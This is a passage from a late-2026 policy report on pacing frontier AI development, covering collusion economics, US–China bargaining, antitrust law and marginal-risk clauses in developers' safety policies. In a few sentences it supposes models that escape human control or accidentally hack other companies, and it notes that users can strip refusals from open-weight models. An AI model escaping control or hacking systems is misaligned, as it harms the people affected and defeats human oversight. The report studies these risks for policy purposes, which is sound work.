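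According to 观察者网, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. He argued that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business anyway. Albergotti (2026) similarly argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions racing to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Mowshowitz had argued in July that individual labs would benefit from moving more of their resources into safety.

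If they are right, safety work recovers some of the sales lost to the delay it causes. Suppose a month of extra work costs a company 5 in sales because rivals catch up a little, but makes its model reliable enough to bring in 3 from new customers, for a net loss of 2. A free model that accidentally hacks into other companies would be a poor substitute for a dependable one. But this argument covers only safety work that customers notice and value. They may not pay extra for protection against a disaster that has never happened, or for a delay in using a new model for research.

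### What the companies have done since

The American companies have kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times had complained in September, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), that the American companies were accelerating on every front while calling for restraint. The newspaper has an interest in discrediting them, but their releases show that agreeing with Amodei's essay didn't stop them from putting out new models. We can't tell from the releases whether the companies would have moved even faster without the essay.

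The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November is the clearest example of a leading developer choosing to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said it wasn't a response to any security incident. Protecting the weights also helps preserve the developer's lead, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once.

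He described six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the public frontier on 3 December. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because postponing one stage of training doesn't stop the company's other research. The company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is a much smaller sacrifice, and Amodei called it experimental. The wait resembles Howard's proposal, but it is brief and doesn't give anyone else access.

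The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors evidently didn't prevent the company from disclosing a delay, although the delay was only six weeks and the decision may have come before the share sale.

Amodei's position on pausing now looks different from the one his company, Anthropic, took in June, when it said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if others verifiably did so. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted laws to pace frontier AI development and to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

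| Party | What it promised or asked for | Condition | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | To slow or temporarily pause | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same | Delayed one training run without waiting for others |
| **Anthropic** | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | None | Begun working with them |
| **OpenAI** | The same access for evaluators | None | Paused some development after the July breach |
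| **xAI** | No slowdown of its own, though Musk agreed with the idea | None | Signed the White House accord |
| **Employees who signed the letter** | Tools for slowing down later | Government support | Published the request |
| **US government** | No slowdown | China would have to pause too, according to Bessent | Obtained voluntary promises on monitoring and audits |
| **Moonshot** | Not a party to the White House accord | None | Published a stronger model |

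Anthropic's rivals can now respond to its delay. In the Fudenberg–Koh model, a leader that slows down gains if its followers stop at the same threshold and loses if they race on. OpenAI's response is the more immediate test because it is so close to Anthropic. A free rival matters later, once the leading companies have shown that they will wait for one another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a careful developer needs to stay in front. Amodei grants that Anthropic could still pull other companies towards good practice from behind, though with less force, and Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to race. If a company can influence its rivals from second place, it loses sales and some influence by using up its lead, but doesn't defeat the purpose of being careful. Amodei answers that the United States as a whole must stay ahead of China. That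 argument concerns the lead of the best American developer, whichever company it is, so it gives Anthropic less reason to worry about falling behind OpenAI than about both of them falling behind a Chinese developer.

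## Is an agreement easier to reach among equals?

Equality helps most when rivals have to hold back without a formal agreement. It matters less when they can negotiate, because the stronger side can offer the weaker one something in return for holding back. The number of rivals also matters, and free models can increase it even as they make the rivals more equal.

### The temptation to cheat

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of competitors that agree to keep prices high. Every member gains if they all keep to the agreement, but any one of them can gain more for a while by undercutting the rest. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

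Suppose that several firms share a monopoly profit of 1 in each period. A firm with share *s* earns *s* for as long as the deal lasts. If it cheats, it takes the whole profit once, and a price war then leaves every firm with nothing. Its discount factor, δ, is what a dollar in the next period is worth to it today. Keeping the deal is worth *s* + *s*δ + *s*δ² and so on, or *s*/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 1. The firm therefore keeps the deal if

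δ ≥ 1 − *s*

The firm with the smallest share has the most to gain by cheating, so the deal depends on that firm. Two equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement. If they split the profit 80/20, the smaller one needs at least 0.8. Ten equal firms need at least 0.9. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derived these thresholds in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission.

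Equality can't make up for a large increase in the number of firms. Two firms that split the profit 70/30 need a discount factor of 0.7, while five equal firms need 0.8. If open-weight releases turned two unequal leaders into five similar ones, tacit restraint would become harder.

A period here is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond. In the previous section's example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm valued a dollar a year from now at 5 cents. If rivals respond within a month, its discount factor is 0.78, which is enough to sustain an agreement among up to four equal firms. If they take three months, it is 0.47, which is too low even for two.

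### When one firm has the better product

Market shares usually reflect an underlying difference between firms, such as one firm's better product. Suppose again that all buyers value the leader's AI model at 10 and the laggard's at 7, and that serving them costs nothing. If the two firms collude, they charge 10 and 7. In a price war the laggard earns nothing, but the leader still earns 3 per customer, so the threat of a price war restrains the leader less.

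The leader will accept half the customers only if its discount factor is at least 0.71. If it gets 59% of them, both firms will keep the deal as long as their discount factors are at least 0.59. If the laggard's model were worth only 4, the leader would never accept an equal split, because it would earn 6 per customer in a price war but an average of only 5 from the deal.

If a third developer gives away a model worth 5, the colluding firms can charge at most 5 and 2. The leader would still earn 3 in a price war, so it now has much less to lose by cheating. The next table shows the lowest discount factor at which both firms keep the deal if they divide the customers in the way that makes it easiest to keep. The values come from applying the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues to this market.

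| Laggard's model is worth | No free model | Free model worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The free model halves the profit that exactly equal firms can share, but it doesn't change the threshold for keeping an agreement, because the gain from cheating and the loss from a price war shrink in the same proportion. If the firms are unequal, the free model makes an agreement harder to keep. Firms also can't use a price war to punish the free model's developer, because that developer already charges nothing.

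Unequal capacity can make an agreement harder or easier to sustain, depending on how much capacity there is. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, studied firms that can each serve a limited number of customers. In a market of 100 customers, three firms that can each serve 40 can sustain collusion with a discount factor (the weight they give to future profits) of 0.33. If one can serve 80 and the others 20 each, the threshold rises to 0.67, because the small firms can't take many customers from the large one to punish it. When capacity is plentiful, inequality can make collusion easier. Three firms that can each serve the whole market need a discount factor of 0.67, while one giant firm and two that can each serve half the market need 0.5. For AI developers, the relevant capacity is chips, so during a shortage the developer with the most chips is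 the hardest to punish for breaking an agreement.

### Newcomers and breakthroughs

Easy entry weakens a deal by reducing the profit that firms expect from keeping it. To keep a deal, two equal firms must value next period's profit at least 0.5 times as much as this period's. If they expect a newcomer to wipe out their profit in half of all periods, that threshold rises to 0.67 under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula. A published model makes entry easier because a newcomer can build on it.

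Breakthroughs have a stronger effect. If there is a 30% chance in each period that one firm will make an advance that drives the other out, the threshold discount factor is 0.71. At 50% or more, no discount factor is high enough. Growth lowers the threshold because it makes future profits larger. In a market that grows by a quarter each period, the threshold for two equal firms is only 0.4, though growth also attracts newcomers.

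Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research "very unlikely" because firms can't easily see what their rivals are doing and because projects are long and uncertain. An agreement to slow AI development is largely an agreement about research, so it would face those problems even if the developers were exactly equal.

### What real cartels look like

Garrod and Olczak note that most theorists agree inequality between firms hinders collusion. The evidence supports this view for tacit collusion, but much less for cartels whose members talk to each other.

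Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined 25 mergers that the European Commission blocked or allowed only with conditions between 1990 and 2004. The mergers affected 222 markets, and the Commission expected tacit collusion in 29 of them. In nearly all of those, the merger would have left two large firms of similar size. These findings reflect the Commission's expectations more than firms' actual conduct.

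When Nestlé bought Perrier in 1992, it planned to pass one of Perrier's brands, Volvic, to its rival BSN. Each company would then have had about 38% of the French bottled-water market. The European Commission thought that two such similar companies would find it much easier to avoid competing, and it approved the purchase only after Nestlé agreed to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third company.

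Laboratory experiments also suggest that the number of firms matters more than whether they are equal. Davies and Olczak cite a review of 19 studies in which players who could not communicate sometimes colluded in pairs but very rarely in larger groups. In a later experiment, prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. The players were often students competing for small sums, so companies with long experience of each other may collude more easily.

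Cartels that authorities have prosecuted had six members on average, often of very unequal size. Authorities don't catch every cartel, so these cases may be unrepresentative. Cartel members can also talk to each other, and experiments show that this makes cooperation much more likely. They can agree on unequal shares and settle disputes before anyone starts a price war.

A moderately unequal group may even reach agreement more easily than a group of equals, because somebody has to pay to organise it. In a model by Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (abstract posted by Sokol), organising a cartel has a fixed cost. Medium inequality works best because one firm is large enough to bear that cost and the small firms still have enough reason to stay. Anthropic's early work with outside evaluators might play a similar role if other developers can adopt the same arrangements more cheaply.

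### Restraint against a shared danger

A price-fixing cartel profits by overcharging its customers, and any free substitute takes away some of that profit. A safety agreement to slow development instead lowers the chance of disaster, and free models don't undermine that benefit while they remain too weak to be dangerous. The agreement therefore needs to include only the developers whose models are near the level of danger, however many others publish weaker ones.

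Cheating also harms the cheat, which shares the risk of disaster, whereas a firm that undercuts a cartel enjoys its extra sales in full.

But cheating on a slowdown is harder to undo. A firm can reverse a price cut in a day, while a developer that has secretly trained a better model keeps it. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a similar problem with factories. If factories last forever and demand never grows, no deal is possible, because a firm can break it by building a factory and its rivals will have no later chance to respond. Rivals do have later chances if factories wear out or demand grows. AI models go out of date within months and demand is growing quickly, so a small lead may be temporary, though a lead in AI that improves itself may last.

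Rivals can also punish a cheat by means other than price, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that joint ventures and supply contracts give them more ways to do so. The Global Times reported that Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. A supplier that can withhold computing power can make a far stronger threat than a price cut, though it would lose a valuable customer by carrying it out.

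### Why a state might refuse second place

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. To get a mutual deal, they want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", which means slowing a rival's AI development from outside, most obviously by denying it chips. The United States would then give up throttling in return for pacing.

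A made-up example shows how the threat could work. Suppose two states value first place at 10, second place at 4 and a disaster at 0. Racing has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. A deal removes that danger and freezes their positions. If they are level, each gets 7, the average of first and second place.

| Laggard's chance of winning if no disaster occurs | Laggard expects from racing | Laggard gets from the deal |
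|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 4 |
| 50% (level) | 5.6 | 7 |

A laggard with little hope of winning accepts a deal that leaves it in second place. A state that is already level with the leader also accepts, because the deal doesn't put it second. A laggard close enough to have a real chance of winning refuses. Narrowing the gap can therefore make a deal harder to reach before it makes one easier.

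The leader can change the laggard's mind in two ways. It can impose controls that cut the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, or it can offer something worth at least 0.64, such as trade concessions or access to chips. The leader would still come out ahead after making that offer, since it expects about 6.6 from racing and 10 from the deal. It would give up less by using controls, if they work, but they also give the laggard a reason to race harder before they take effect.

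Free models could make an agreement easier to reach if they make second place more attractive. If second place were worth 6, the laggard with a 30% chance would expect 5.8 from racing and would accept the deal. A country with free access to nearly the best AI might well find second place tolerable for its economy, but it is less likely to find it tolerable for its armed forces.

A leader with a very wide margin may see no need for a deal. If it can slow down alone and still be sure of winning safely, it already expects 10. An agreement could only leave it worse off, for example by requiring inspections or concessions.

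NIPP (2026), a paper from the US National Institute for Public Policy, takes nearly the opposite view of China. It says China strongly favours international AI arms control, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The two views are partly compatible, because a trailing country may welcome a deal that lets it catch up while the leader stops, but reject one that stops both. NIPP's claim about cheating is a prediction, but an agreement would have to provide for cheating even if it is only a possibility.

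### Battleships and missiles

Past arms agreements allow a rough test of whether parity makes agreement possible.

| Year | Proposal | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Fixed ratios for battleships | Japan couldn't match American shipbuilding | Japan accepted third place |
| 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Only the United States had the bomb | The Soviet Union refused |
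| 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests except underground | United States well ahead | Both agreed |
| 1964 | Freeze on long-range missiles and bombers | United States ahead, Soviet Union building quickly | The Soviet Union refused |
| 1972 | Limits on missiles and missile defences | Roughly level | Both agreed |
| 1987 | Removal of intermediate-range missiles | Soviet Union had more | Both agreed |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure and settled for 60%. Its leaders knew that the United States could easily outbuild them, which had much the same effect as a threat of throttling. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers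 had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew how far it could push.

Britain, the traditional leader, accepted equality because it couldn't afford to outbuild the United States either. The ratios stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, though the powers began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Many Japanese officers resented their country's inferior ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan, the weaker party, had accepted an unequal deal but abandoned it once it wanted equality enough to risk another race.

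The history of nuclear talks gives more support to the idea that parity makes agreement easier. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed an arms freeze that would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and the Soviets refused. By the time talks began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. The two countries signed the first agreements from those talks in 1972.

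Besides having reached parity, each side could by then count the other's missile silos from space, and both wanted to avoid an expensive competition in missile defences. These causes are hard to separate. The 1972 agreement also wasn't strictly equal, since it allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers while the United States had more warheads and bombers, but both sides could sign it because neither thought it was conceding defeat.

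The 1963 test ban shows that unequal powers can agree on a limit that doesn't lock in their ranking, since both could still improve their weapons by testing underground. The 1987 treaty shows that a state can accept much larger cuts than its rival when it has other reasons to end the contest. Parity therefore looks helpful but not necessary, and it matters most when a deal would freeze everyone's position.

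Some proposals for AI resemble the Washington ratios. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests keeping a fixed American advantage in computing power by tying the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China makes itself. The United States could do this without a treaty or China's consent. But China would have no obligations in return, and it would have a reason to improve its own chips, since each improvement would let it import better ones.

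AI negotiators would have less time than the missile negotiators, whose talks took two and a half years. The AI frontier changes drastically in that time, and Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on principles and on ways to talk. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. In September 2026, fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Xi and President Trump, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that the United States afterwards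 announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

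None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become or puts either country in second place, which may be why both governments could accept it. A limit on capability would be much harder to agree on. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and American officials say the same. If China's leaders believe these statements, they will expect any American proposal to preserve the American lead.

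Chinese commentators read the September proposals that way. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies struggling to stay ahead naturally want everyone else to slow down. Qi also cites Stanford University's finding that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. Qi writes for the state-run Global Times, so these quotations are better evidence of China's public position than of what its leaders would accept in private.

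The nuclear precedent may not reassure them either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

China also has an alternative to a deal with the United States. By July 2026 it was setting up a competing body for AI governance and backing open models, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). As more countries come to depend on Chinese models, China loses less by staying out of an American arrangement.

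American leverage depends on chip controls that work. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and expects something in between. Goldstein and Salib's bargain needs elements of both, because the United States can only trade away controls it has shown it can enforce.

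### Can competitors lawfully slow down together?

Under competition law, Anthropic may delay its own training, and OpenAI may respond by delaying too, as long as each decides for itself, but a promise between them to delay could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits.

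Authorities have applied antitrust rules to research before. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Both cases involved technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might harm it. But they would still be competitors agreeing to develop something more slowly.

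A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement under American antitrust law. In 1978 an association of American engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would have a better defence if their agreement covered only testing or the sharing of safety information. European law is more flexible, and permits some restrictions if customers get a fair share of the benefits and the agreement goes no further than necessary.

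Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a rival to raise prices, partly through remarks to investors. An offer to pause training if others do is very different from an offer to raise prices, but making an invitation in public doesn't by itself make it lawful.

Developers have several ways round the problem:

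- **Ask the government to act.** American law lets competitors lobby together, so the employees' letter and its corporate endorsements were on safe ground. If a law then requires every developer to slow down, they don't need an agreement.
- **Use a common auditor.** In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett describe a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if it finds dangerous capabilities. This reduces direct contact between rivals, but a promise to follow the auditor could still count as an agreement.
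- **Get an exemption.** Congress could exempt agreements about specific dangers. During the pandemic in 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision, with some protection from antitrust suits.

Altman is right that OpenAI can act on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption, as long as it acts alone. A joint slowdown might need an exemption, which would also make equality among developers less important because they could negotiate openly and compensate those who give up most. Without an exemption, developers are mostly limited to watching and copying one another, which in experiments works mainly between two firms.

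### Whom would a slowdown protect?

David Sacks called the September proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the Global Times that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits while smaller ones would struggle. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take 1% of the income of a company earning $1 billion, but half the income of one earning $20 million.

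By contrast, a slowdown that binds only the leaders lets the developers of free models catch up. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability would also spare most small developers, but not those like Moonshot that publish models near the frontier.

The leaders could still profit from a joint slowdown by saving on development. Suppose two of them would each spend $2 billion on a new model and end up level again. If both skip it, each saves $2 billion and their customers are left with the old models. A free model that is nearly as good makes this much less attractive, because customers will switch to it if the leaders stop improving theirs. Open-weight models therefore partly protect customers from this kind of collusion, which competition law exists to prevent. A slowdown that also stopped others from publishing such models would remove that protection.

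The charge of protectionism fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Delaying Anthropic's own training costs the company sales, but restricting distillation and China's access to chips slows the companies that undercut it. Amodei replies that a slowdown without those restrictions would let China take the lead. He would support the restrictions whether he wanted to protect Anthropic's business or to keep China from leading, so his support reveals little about his motives. Leading developers would reveal more about theirs by accepting a limit that cost them money, expired unless an independent body renewed it, and left others free to publish models below the level of danger.

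## Can safety standards hold when a near-frontier model is free to download?

A safety standard can cover a model that is free to download, but the developer has to do nearly all the work of meeting it before release. Afterwards, the developer can't monitor, repair or recall the copies people have downloaded. Free models could also weaken the standards for closed ones, because several leading developers' policies let them relax their safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model without any.

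### What a developer can't do after publication

| A standard can tell the developer to | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes | Yes, but the tests must allow for later changes by anyone |
| Make it refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes, but users can remove the refusals |
| Monitor use and ban abusers | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
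| Correct a flaw after release | Yes, for all users at once | Only for users who choose the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | Only until publication |

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A similar order against an open-weight model could shut down its developer's own service, but it wouldn't remove the copies on other people's computers.

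Testing is also harder for a published model, because the model has to be safe even with tools that nobody has invented yet. When somebody finds a new way to misuse a closed model, its developer can test it again and change it.

Most people who use a large open model don't run it themselves, because it needs more chips than they own. They pay a hosting company, which can monitor them much as a closed developer would. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies and users to secure their systems. Such rules would catch careless or casual abusers, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could still run the model privately.

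Safeguards on a closed model keep an ability away from determined attackers only until an open model has it too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that delay at six to seven months for hacking.

### How marginal-risk clauses work

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. A marginal-risk clause in a developer's safety policy lets the developer relax safeguards if rivals have already released comparable models without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reasoning in the policies of at least six of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025. The paper notes that the same argument would sound odd in aviation, where no regulator would let a company cut safety because a competitor had more fatal accidents.

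Before relaxing its safeguards, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has passed the same danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues think a developer could easily misjudge a closed rival, either by trusting exaggerated claims about its model or by missing safeguards that it keeps secret. A free model is the clearest trigger for such a clause because open weights remove much of that doubt. Anyone can test the model, and its safeguards offer little protection against a determined attacker because users can remove them.

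The effect on total risk is harder to judge. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a closed model's safeguards stop 90% of those who try it. Then an equally capable free model without safeguards appears. If all 100 switch to it, the closed model's safeguards no longer prevent anything. But if only 40 know about the free model and can run it, the other 60 still try the closed one, and 6 of them get help. In total, 46 people get help, compared with 100 if the closed model's developer drops its safeguards. Attackers may also achieve more with two unsafeguarded models than with one, if the models have different strengths.

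The reasoning works less well for accidents. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other models exist. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of ten such models escapes is 9.6%, assuming the risks are independent.

### What four developers' policies allow

The current policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

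| Policy | What a rival's release can affect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| **Anthropic**, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic goes ahead when the risk from AI as a whole is high | Anthropic must publish its reasoning, and its board and oversight trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
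| **Google DeepMind**, April 2026 | Whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, and how well Google must protect the weights | The comparison is one consideration among several |
| **Meta**, April 2026 | The outside models with which Meta compares its own | A model that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe needs safeguards |

OpenAI promised to stay more protective than its rival to avoid a race to the bottom. That promise means little if users can strip the rival's safeguards away, because almost any protection is then better. OpenAI's clause also relies on two broad levels of capability, High and Critical, so a free model that has just reached High is on the same level as a closed one that has almost reached Critical, although the closed one could do far more damage. In that case, only the clause's condition about adding no meaningful risk would stop OpenAI from relaxing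 its safeguards too far. The clause may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company began the rewrite after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

Google's wording is looser. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations". It applies this reasoning to misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking. For models that could automate AI research, Google doesn't list the comparison with other public models among its considerations for release, though it may still match how other developers protect their weights.

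Meta has tightened its test for whether a model is critical. Under its February 2025 policy, a model was critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model, so a single free model of equal ability would have kept every other model from meeting the test. In the version that accompanied *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta changed the test to "substantially contribute", which several models can meet at once.

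Anthropic has moved the other way. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By 2025, the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations by itself.

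Two remaining promises in Anthropic's policy depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are. Both cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither condition would hold if a careless open developer were a few months behind, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and one of its competitors would be unsafe. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. Its six-week training delay in November, announced when it had no clear lead over OpenAI, suggests it meant this.

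One release could lower several developers' safeguards in turn, until the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Suppose a free model passes a threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards slightly in response. Google can then point to two public models with weaker protection when it argues that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. If Google does so, Anthropic can point to three. Each company may be right that its own change adds little, but the changes add up.

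### Has anyone used one?

No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that it was preparing for a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, and that this had not yet happened. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used it. Google makes the comparison as part of its ordinary release decisions, and outsiders might never learn that it had changed the outcome.

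Similar reasoning has influenced at least one release. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025 after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was arguably a larger step, because it changed the company's obligations in anticipation of careless rivals, before any particular release had forced the change.

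There is a reasonable case for these clauses. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate work, which is worthwhile only if they prevent harm. If attackers can get the same help free elsewhere, strict filters inconvenience honest customers and protect nobody. Anthropic also argues that a careful developer that stops while others continue loses its ability to do safety research. A company may also be more likely to keep a rule with a published exception than one that is too burdensome to follow.

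The case is strongest where the free model is well known, easy to run and just as useful to attackers. It is weak for accidents and loss of control, where each unsafe model adds its own risk. The clauses might not help a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare the company to a mine whose worker also inhaled asbestos at four other mines. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though precautions at only one mine would not have saved the worker. A company that recognised a danger and then lowered its guard would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

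### Who bears the cost of a standard?

A free model lowers the price the leader can charge, which limits how much safety spending that price can cover. Suppose customers value the leader's model at 10 and a free one at 8, and each costs 5 to run. Hosting companies charge 5 for the free model, so customers gain 3 by using it. The leader can therefore charge at most 7, which leaves it 2 after running costs.

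| Who must meet a standard that costs 1 | Price of the free model | Price of the leader's model | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Only the leader | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Everyone | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If only the leader has to meet the standard, the leader can't pass the cost on to customers. At a cost of 2 it would earn nothing, and above 2 it would lose money on every sale. If companies that host the free model have to meet the standard too, their price also rises and the leader keeps its margin. A leader that resists a strict standard for itself alone may therefore accept the same standard for everyone.

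Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin put OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead. If safeguards added 20% to the running cost in this example, they would take half of the leader's margin. If the free model then improved from 8 to 9, the safeguards would take the whole margin. Some customers will pay extra for safeguards, which reduces the net cost, but they probably won't pay extra for safeguards that protect only strangers.

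An exemption for open models benefits their developers, the companies that host them or sell chips to run them, and customers, who in the example pay 7 instead of 8 for the leader's model. The leader loses, and the public gets less protection. Distillation makes the exemption more valuable, because it can reproduce a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

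A rule that open models can't meet has the reverse effect. If the law required every developer to be able to withdraw its model, free models would disappear. If no closed rival were close behind, the leader could then charge 10 and keep 5, instead of 2, before paying for the standard. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer rules modelled on their own practices. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that existing standards mostly reflect those practices, and that open developers near the frontier face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply.

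A fairer standard would specify a result, such as that the model must not give people without expertise serious help in making a biological weapon, even after someone has modified it. Closed developers could meet it by monitoring their users, and open developers by making sure the model lacks the knowledge. Open models would fail more often, but they would fail because of what people could do with them, rather than because the rule was written for developers who control their users.

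### Safeguards that survive publication

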